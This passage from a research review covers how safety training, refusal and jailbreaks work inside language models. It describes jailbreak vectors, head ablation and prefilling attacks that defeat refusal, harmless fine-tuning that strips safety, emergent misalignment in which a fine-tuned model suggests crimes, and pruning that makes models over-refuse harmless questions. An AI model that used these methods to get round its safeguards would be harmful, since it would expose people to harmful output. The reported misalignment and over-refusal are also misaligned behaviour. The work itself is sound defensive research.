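In Mistral and Qwen, a stronger harm signal usually led to refusal, so the two were connected. Llama mostly wrote something dark and attached a warning. Many of the prompts asked for stories, and a grim story does not necessarily call for a refusal, so these responses are not clear evidence of recognition without refusal. As the last column shows, the refusal direction worked as a near-complete switch only in Llama, and only on one dataset.

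In a further test on harmful requests, Wu and colleagues switched off the refusal heads and added the harm direction at up to 20 times its base strength. The models never refused, which suggests that the harm signal triggers refusal through those heads. This is expected, because the researchers had selected the heads for their importance to refusal. The answers also became more explicit and toxic as the harm signal grew. The direction may therefore represent harmful subject matter as much as a judgement that the request is harmful, and a model could use the subject matter to write its answer.

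### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

In other experiments, jailbreaks appear to reduce the harm signal itself. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change the jailbreak caused in the activations at the end of the request. In the four models most susceptible to jailbreaks, the vectors for different types were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66. In three of these models, jailbreak vectors also pointed clearly away from the harmfulness direction.

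The researchers built their harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording and sentence structure. The similar wording and structure guards against the problem Wang and colleagues found, in which probes learned how harmful requests were phrased. In most models, activations on successful jailbreaks lay less along the harmfulness direction than those on the same requests without a jailbreak.

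The size of the drop in the harm signal did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. Burying the request among unrelated tasks and asking for the answer as a poem reduced the signal most, but other types of jailbreak succeeded more often. One persona attack succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen1.5-14B, although it reduced the signal comparatively little. Ball and colleagues conclude that weakening the harm signal contributes to most jailbreaks but is not the only way they work.

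They tested this by steering. For jailbreaks that had succeeded, they subtracted the jailbreak vector of the same or another type while the model ran, then repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from the vector. The table gives the average share of jailbreaks that still worked:

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
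| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

Restoring the harm component clearly mattered in every model except MPT. But the vectors without it still stopped more jailbreaks than random vectors, so they contained something else that affects refusal. The Llama figures come from only 37 to 50 tests per model.

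This counts against Zhao and colleagues only to the extent that the two groups measured the same thing. Ball and colleagues subtracted the activations for answered harmless requests from those for refused harmful ones, the comparison that gives $(4, 4)$ in the example. Reading the activations at the end of the request should reduce refusal's share of the result, if Zhao and colleagues are right about the positions. As a check, Ball and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the average over every token of the request. The harm signal still fell under jailbreaks, but by less in every model except MPT. So the original drop probably included some loss of the refusal signal, though much of it may have been a real weakening of the harm signal.

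### Refusal and assent in competition

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) also reports that jailbreaks make harmful requests look safe inside the model. The researchers tried seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and trained probes at every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless. In the last layers, they still classified some attacks as harmless but classified others as harmful. A number of attacks succeeded even though their activations stayed near those of ordinary harmful requests.

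The probes read the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal for refusal but not for harm. When He and colleagues converted the probes' directions into words, two of the three types of probe gave mostly words of assent, such as "Sure", at one end and words of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", at the other. The probes may therefore have labeled many prompts "safe" only because the model was about to answer them. The early-layer results are even weaker, because the probes for Llama-2-7B reached their full accuracy only around layer 10.

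Their measurements of individual attention heads add something that a single harm or refusal score would miss. In Llama-2-7B, one head contributed most to refusal words and another to words of assent. He and colleagues scaled each head's activity so that 1 was its average on the requests that normally activate it:

| Type of prompt | Assent head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
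| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Automatically varied templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Optimised nonsense text | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The results table from He and colleagues shows that two attacks, optimised nonsense text and rewriting by another model, left the refusal head at full strength while the assent head became almost as active as on harmless requests. In these cases, assent seems to have outweighed refusal even though refusal did not weaken. This contradicts their summary, which says that every attack suppresses refusal as well as strengthening assent.

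It also matters when the activations are measured. Some replies began with a refusal and then turned into a harmful answer. In one of these, the refusal head was highly active for the first few tokens, then became less active, and the model began to help. Reading the activations only at the start would have suggested that the model's safeguards had worked.

### Heads that stay active during an attack

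*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) gives further evidence that jailbreaks can leave safety-related signals partly intact. The researchers collected pairs of prompts in which the model refused a plain harmful request but answered a disguised version. About 10,000 attack attempts produced only 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. The researchers then traced the refusal direction back through the attention blocks to measure how much each attention head contributed to it.

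About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, contributed to refusal on plain requests but much less under attack. A slightly smaller group, mostly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more under attack than on plain requests. To test the first group, Yin and colleagues pushed eight of its heads away from refusal on requests that the models normally refused. The rate of harmful answers rose from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Doing the same to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. So suppressing a few early heads is enough to make the models comply, although real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

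Yin and colleagues interpret the second group's activity as a lasting internal representation of harm. But they measured it along the refusal direction, just after the end of the request, so it might equally be part of a refusal signal that never reached the output. These heads also responded no more strongly than the suppressed ones to the harmful words themselves. The text of the attack, however, strongly activated the persistent heads and inhibited the suppressed ones, so the persistent heads may partly be detecting language typical of jailbreaks.

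The signal was also weaker under attack than on plain requests, with average absolute activity in the middle layers falling by 44% in Llama-2-7B and 28% in Llama-3-8B. Ablating the persistent heads lowered it by a further 18% and 14%, respectively, so other components must supply most of what remains.

The harm signal that survives is still useful for detecting attacks. On one set of attack prompts, using a small Gemma model's refusals to flag harmful requests gave an F1 score of 0.270, while a detector reading the model's activations scored 0.976. WildGuard, which reads only text, scored 0.970. The activations therefore contained the information needed to identify the attacks, but hardly more than the text did.

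### The argument for the activation explanation

The case for the activation explanation has three premises:

1. The model represents the harm while it is giving the harmful answer.
2. Its refusal signal is weak at that time.
3. Restoring the refusal signal restores refusal.

The conclusion is that the failure lies between recognising harm and refusing.

The evidence that the model represents the harm is good for plainly worded requests. Zhao and colleagues found that these tended to group with other harmful requests even when the model answered them. For jailbreaks, the strength of the evidence depends on the attack, and reading a single harmfulness direction could miss some kinds of harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that the directions for different kinds of harm in the open model Olmo 3 7B are related but distinct.

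A more serious difficulty is that a harm signal can be detectable but too weak to trigger refusal. Suppose the model in the two-coordinate example refuses only when harm exceeds 4, and a jailbreak lowers harm from 5 to 3.5. The request is still closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1, so a test based on grouping would count the harm as recognised. The connection between harm and refusal works normally in this case, and the model answers because the harm signal is too weak. If another jailbreak leaves harm at 5 and the model still doesn't refuse, the connection has failed.

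Researchers can distinguish weak recognition of harm from a weak connection between recognition and refusal by raising the harm signal to its usual level and checking whether refusal returns. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they strengthened a missing feature for making a weapon. Refusal returned, which points to weak recognition. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harm direction at layer 10 affected refusal words, but the effect faded before the output, which suggests a weak connection.

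The refusal signal is weak under many of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues studied, and under nested fiction in *JailbreakScope*. Other attacks leave the refusal head at full strength and activate the assent head. In those cases, the model fails after the refusal signal has formed, when it converts competing signals into its next word.

Restoring refusal by adding the refusal direction proves little, because the same intervention makes models refuse harmless requests. Ball and colleagues provide a better test. Their vectors without the harm component stopped more jailbreaks than random vectors did, and they did not strengthen the measured harm signal. But the study did not show that models still answered harmless requests. Swain and Dutta tried restoring a single safety feature, which rarely brought refusal back.

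The argument is strongest for models that further training has taught to comply, because their refusals disappear while the harm signal hardly changes. It also fits plainly worded harmful requests that a model answers, and some persona and persuasion attacks. Attacks that bury a request among other tasks or turn it into a poem probably weaken recognition and also change something else, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The argument doesn't apply to requests whose harm the model has not yet identified, such as one that hides a weapon's name in a puzzle. If the refusal signal is at full strength and the signal to comply still outweighs it, a stronger harm signal might not help. A fix would then have to weaken the signal to comply or give the refusal signal more influence over the next word.

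## What safety training and later fine-tuning change inside the model

Zhao and colleagues found that further training can make a model accept harmful requests while barely changing its internal signal of harm. Safety training may have created the refusals in an equally limited way, by changing when the model uses its ability to produce harmful text rather than deleting that ability. If so, a new prompt or a little more training might bring the harmful text back.

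### Toxic neurons that survive training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI. They looked at individual MLP neurons. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, both made of weights, and the block's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \phi(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i.$$

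The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the residual stream $h$, and the value is what the neuron adds to $h$. The function $\phi$ brings negative responses close to zero. The researchers trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, then looked for neurons whose values pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made insults and obscenities more likely.

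They then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights hardly changed, with cosine similarity to the old weights staying above 0.99 even in the toxic neurons. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons had together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly.

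Suppose a toxic neuron has the key $(1, 0)$ and the residual stream is $(2, 1)$, so the dot product is 2. If training shifts the stream to $(0.2, 1)$, the dot product falls to 0.2 although the neuron is unchanged. Multiplying the key by ten brings the dot product back to 2. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten, and its toxicity returned to 0.458.

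This shows that the model could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked by quieting those neurons, because amplifying toxic neurons tenfold might make any model more toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation with activation patching. In four models without DPO training, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 16.5% in Mistral-7B, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

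The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the output away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity by a smaller total amount. The value vectors from before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. So Lee and colleagues were right that DPO leaves the toxic components in place, but bypassing a few of them explains little of DPO's effect in larger models.

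Toxic language needs no special facts, so these experiments are about a model's propensity to produce it, not its knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training did not change where the models store facts, although it adapted how they represent knowledge and added some new representations. The refusal direction differed between the base and post-trained models.

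### The wrapper claim

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models trained on artificial tasks, so that they knew which abilities each model had. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often the letter "a" occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had one more "b" than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

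They call an addition like this a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a simple change such as $g(n) = n + 1$. When they pruned just 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting "a" and lost much of its new ability. They could also still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's activations using probes.

The wrapper appeared most clearly when the researchers fine-tuned with a low learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly at each step, and when the old ability offered a shortcut. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning could change the underlying computation. The claim is therefore about what fine-tuning tends to do under common conditions.

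Safety training also seems to change how a model produces harmful answers internally, rather than just adding a wrapper. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights needed for harmful answers are easier to separate from those needed for other tasks in aligned models than in their pretrained versions. In successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, this separation grew gradually during post-training, especially after training on preferences. A wrapper around an unchanged ability would not have this effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, also cautions that the evidence does not show that post-training changes only style or that safety is only a filter added at the end.

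### Refusal in the first few tokens

Safety training can also be limited in how much of an answer it affects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave aligned Llama and Gemma models and their base versions the same harmful answers and compared the models' predictions at each token. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the difference at position $k$ is

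$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose that at the first token the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the aligned model does the reverse. The divergence is about 1.76. If the models later split two possible tokens 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.4, it is only 0.02. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real models, with much larger divergences over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer.

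The opening of an answer matters because the rest tends to follow from it. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. They suggest that base models learn in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. When they instead gave aligned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

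Qi and colleagues trace the problem to safety training, which rarely teaches the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers for SFT do not naturally include such refusals. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

If the first few words largely determine the rest, the model mostly settles whether to refuse before it writes anything. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the end of the prompt group by whether the model refuses. Recognising the harm partway through an answer may therefore be too late to stop it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, but is much clearer when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's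 turn than at the ordinary tokens of the answer. The model can detect the harm from its own text, but its activations show little sign of it during writing.

Other training methods can affect tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

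### Harmless training that removes refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it gave no harmful answers on a standard test. When they then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, the rate of harmful answers rose to 85.7%. Without the extra safety training, the rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B.

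The loss of other abilities was not always small, though the researchers call it mild by comparison. In the Llama model whose rate of harmful answers reached 85.7%, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights, did less damage. With LoRA, the rate of harmful answers was 24.5% after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000.

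To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues took the residual stream after each layer and converted it into token scores as if that layer were the last. They then compared the highest score for a refusal word with the highest score for a word of compliance:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \text{refusal}} z_\ell(t) \;-\; \max_{t \in \text{compliance}} z_\ell(t).$$

Here $z_\ell(t)$ is the score of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. In the safe model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Under two attacks, He and colleagues saw assent outweigh refusal in a similar way.

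The researchers also copied the safe model's residual stream after the last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin in favour of refusal. Copying at that point should carry over nearly the whole difference wherever it arose, because the model then only rescales the vector and converts it into token scores. Better evidence that late layers matter is that copying at earlier layers restored less of the margin.

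After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples had weakened refusal, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Making answers begin with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training. Guo and colleagues take both results as signs that the model had retained what it learned about safety. The second result is weak evidence, since Qi and colleagues got an even larger drop in base models that had never had safety training. The first is stronger evidence, but the researchers checked the repaired models' other abilities on exam benchmarks, which would not reveal whether the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

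### The inference from quick recovery

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers on their test rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Researchers often conclude from results like these that the model must already have had the relevant knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

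1. Before the extra training, the model does not give certain harmful information.
2. The extra training does not contain that information.
3. Afterwards, the model gives it correctly.
4. The information must therefore have come from what the model had already learned.

Guo and colleagues' experiment satisfies the second premise best, because ordinary instructions contain no harmful procedures. Separate research also gives reason to doubt that a short round of fine-tuning teaches many facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model already knows, and that forcing in new knowledge at this stage makes the model hallucinate more.

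The argument fails if the training data contains the answers. Suppose a model scores 25% on 100 four-option questions, which is what guessing would give, and researchers then train it on text that answers 30 of them. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

With $k = 0.3$, that is 47.5%, so a rise to that level could come entirely from the new text. A rise to 70% would require $k = 0.6$, and the other 30 answers would have to come from another source. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only on facts that the training text neither states nor implies. This precaution matters most for claims that fine-tuning reverses unlearning, where the training text is often on the same subject as the test.

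The third premise can also fail, because Qi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues had language models judge whether answers were harmful, not whether the procedures in them would work. If a model stops refusing but makes up the details, the experiment shows that its propensity changed quickly but gives little evidence about the facts it stores.

A model may also learn a missing ability quickly. To measure how quickly, researchers need a comparison model that never had it. Jain and colleagues provided one with small models that write simple stories. They trained some models to write stories with plot twists, trained them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The comparison model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, using one of the methods for suppressing them:

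| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to stop | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model recovered faster, which suggests it had kept something from its earlier training. But the comparison model caught up, so a high final score would not have been evidence of what either model knew at the start. The percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

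Even sound evidence of quick recovery supports only a claim about facts or skills. Showing that the model still recognised the requests as harmful while answering them requires a separate measurement.

### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow task "emergent misalignment", and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

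Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

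The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misaligned answers, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

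Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test questions. In the largest model, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62%. The researchers also steered each model with 50 features picked at random from those that had changed most. In the three models with reported averages, these features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning.

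Those averages are low because only about a fifth of the chosen features had a clear effect. The degree to which fine-tuning had activated a feature did not predict how well it worked for steering. So the features can control misalignment, but fine-tuning probably does not work through the single most effective one. Steering with some features caused misalignment in a normal model but did not remove it from a fine-tuned one.

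Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The effect therefore depended on the form of the text, or something about how language models phrase it, as well as the subject matter.

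Emergent misalignment changes what a model tends to do rather than what it knows. Lessons in bad car maintenance contain no information about robbing banks, and GPT-4o already knew that bank robbery was a way to get money. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score that was higher for wrong answers. Such a score carries almost no factual content. Training on about 200 good examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

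A loss of refusal doesn't fully explain the effect either. Many of the test questions are harmless, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so a safe model has no reason to refuse them. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. Orgad and colleagues reduced the effect by pruning a small set of weights before the fine-tuning.

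### Changed behaviour with intact geometry

Persona features leave a visible trace in the activations, but some changes in safety behaviour do not show up in standard measurements. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried to detect whether someone had tampered with a model's safety training without asking it to answer harmful requests. The method takes 16 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, computes the difference in means, and measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

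$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}.$$

The two $\mu$ terms are the groups' average positions along the direction, and $s$ is their typical spread. Messenger compared 14 models and also put 20 harmful requests to each. Five of them are versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.69 | 75% |
| Official aligned model | 5.67 | 57% |
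| Aligned model with its refusal direction removed | 3.33 | 93% |
| Dolphin, fine-tuned on data with refusals filtered out | 1.38 | 82% |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned to be "uncensored" | 5.45 | 97% |

DarkIdol answered nearly everything, yet its separation was almost the same as that of the aligned model it came from. Its separation was at least 4.01 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the network. The base model's low separation suggests that post-training also makes a model represent harm more distinctly, at least at the last token of the prompt, where Messenger took the measurements.

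This result comes from one model and 20 requests. The 95% confidence interval for DarkIdol's separation runs from 2.36 to 6.08, so a real drop could have gone unnoticed. The official model already answered 57% of the requests, according to a scoring method that looks for refusal phrases near the start of the reply. Messenger reports that DarkIdol's direction was preserved, but the paper doesn't give a cosine similarity for it, though it does for three other altered models.

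The evidence from DarkIdol supports only part of the activation explanation. The model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones and answers the harmful ones anyway, but nobody has located where its activations fail to turn recognition into refusal. Its activations or its final conversion of them into tokens must differ from the original model's, because otherwise the two models would give the same answers. The difference could be in a direction that Messenger did not measure, at later tokens of the reply, or in the last few layers, which the measurements left out and where Guo and colleagues found signs of the largest change.

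It could also be in the weights that convert the last activation into token scores. If so, every activation before the first word could be normal, and the activation explanation would be wrong about this model. Messenger did not test which of these is true.

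## Which parts of the network produce harmful answers

A failed refusal explains why a model starts to answer a harmful request, but not how it writes the answer. The model might produce working malware or abuse using the same weights it uses for harmless text, or the harmful text might depend on some separate weights. Orgad and colleagues set small groups of weights to zero and found a group that harmful answers depend on much more than other tasks do. Ganguli and Moraffah changed activations instead and concluded that harmful answers arise in the late MLP blocks.

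### Scoring weights for pruning

To choose which weights to prune, Orgad and colleagues first disabled refusal in each model and had it answer 412 harmful requests. They then estimated how much every weight had contributed to those answers. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, a higher $L$ means a less likely answer, and the score of a weight $W$ is

$$I(W) = W \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

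The derivative is the rate at which $L$ changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so $L$ changes by roughly $-I(W)$. Take two invented weights:

| Weight | Value | Derivative | Score | Change in $L$ if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Removing weight A makes the harmful answer about 18% less likely, while removing weight B, which suppresses the answer, makes it about 16% more likely. A method that ignored the sign of the score would count both weights as important to the answer, so the researchers kept the sign and considered only weights that, like A, make the harmful answer more likely.

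Some of these weights also matter for ordinary tasks. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because a large effect in either direction was a reason to leave a weight alone. The pruned set was

$$S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{harmless}}(p),$$

the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers minus the top fraction $p$ for harmless ones. They tuned $p$ and $q$ on 100 further harmful requests.

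The main experiments used aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001% is 80,000 weights.

### How much harmful output pruning removed

The researchers tested the pruned models on 150 new requests of five kinds, including malware, hate speech and physical harm, under several classes of jailbreak. They also ran one attack on a separate set of 400 requests. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, where 1 is the most harmful, before and after pruning:

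| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation combined with a persona | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

In the hardest test, the attack removed the weights that support refusal and also supplied the opening of a compliant answer. The pruned Llama model scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 before pruning, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. On the requests used for tuning, which came from the same dataset as the pruning examples, the best settings had cut harmfulness by 92% to 97% while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most ten percentage points. Pruning therefore seems to work less well on unfamiliar requests.

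The effect depended on which weights were pruned. Pruning random weights of similar size, spread over the network in the same way, changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the highest-scoring ones did, especially under the stronger attacks.

The pruned models kept most of their other abilities. Llama's accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64%, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction-following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused too much. Llama refused 2.3% of harmless questions about personal finance before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14-billion-parameter version apologised first in 73.0% of cases.

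Pruning makes models refuse more, but Orgad and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the fall in harmful answers, because harmfulness also fell when they had removed the refusal weights. In that condition, the models often wrote broken text instead of an answer. Some of Llama's broken text was warnings repeated in a loop, which suggests that removing those weights had not switched refusal off completely. Refusals that the model could no longer complete may therefore have caused part of the apparent loss of ability.

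### Weights shared across kinds of harm

The researchers tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights by pruning weights chosen using one kind and testing the model on another. They first removed examples that belonged to both kinds, such as malware that steals personal data when the test was about privacy. Pruning weights chosen from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Most other pairs gave similar results. The sets of weights for different kinds of harm overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with weights chosen from trivia questions.

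This transfer is evidence against the knowledge explanation of what the pruned weights do. Facts about malware don't help a model write hate speech, so weights that matter for both are unlikely to store those facts. They more likely support a propensity to produce harmful answers, or some step in composing an answer that models take only for harmful requests. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, described the weights as general across harm types. The current version claims only that different kinds of harm share some components.

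The researchers also used the same procedure on factual knowledge, pruning weights that supported correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions. As they pruned more of these weights, trivia accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers declined roughly in proportion in all three models. So the method can't isolate every ability, and harmful answers appear to rely on the same general mechanisms for recalling facts as other answers do. Trivia questions cover facts of every kind, though, so this experiment does not show whether a narrow set of dangerous facts could be removed.

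### Separation during training

Harmful answers are easier to separate from other abilities in aligned models than in most base models. The fullest evidence comes from successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, which its developers released at each stage of training. For each version, the table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while costing no more than ten percentage points of trivia accuracy:

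| Training stage | Opening of an answer supplied | Refusal weights removed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning OLMo worked mainly by making it refuse more often. Its refusal rate rose from 46% to 96%, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers also removed the refusal weights. After DPO, the benefit remained even without those weights. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first adds a refusal mechanism and later concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembled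 OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. Pruning reduced its harmful answers by 90.4%, but by only 39.7% once the refusal weights were removed.

The base versions of Qwen fit this account less well. When the models were given the opening of an answer, pruning reduced harmfulness by 97.2% in the 14-billion-parameter base model and 96.3% in its aligned version. The researchers note that the base model already refused or gave warnings in 48% of cases, so its pretraining text may have contained examples of refusal. They also caution that DPO may not be the cause in OLMo, and that the effects of safety training are hard to tell apart from those of additional training in general. A controlled experiment would have to vary only the safety training.

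How well pruning separates harmful answers from other abilities also depends on model size. Among aligned Qwen2.5 models, pruning failed to separate them at 1.5 billion parameters, did so only with considerable damage to other abilities at 7 billion, and worked best at 14 and 32 billion.

### Producing harm and understanding it

If the pruned weights held a model's whole understanding of harm, removing them should also make it worse at recognising and explaining harm. The researchers tested these abilities separately on two of the models:

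| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1 | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
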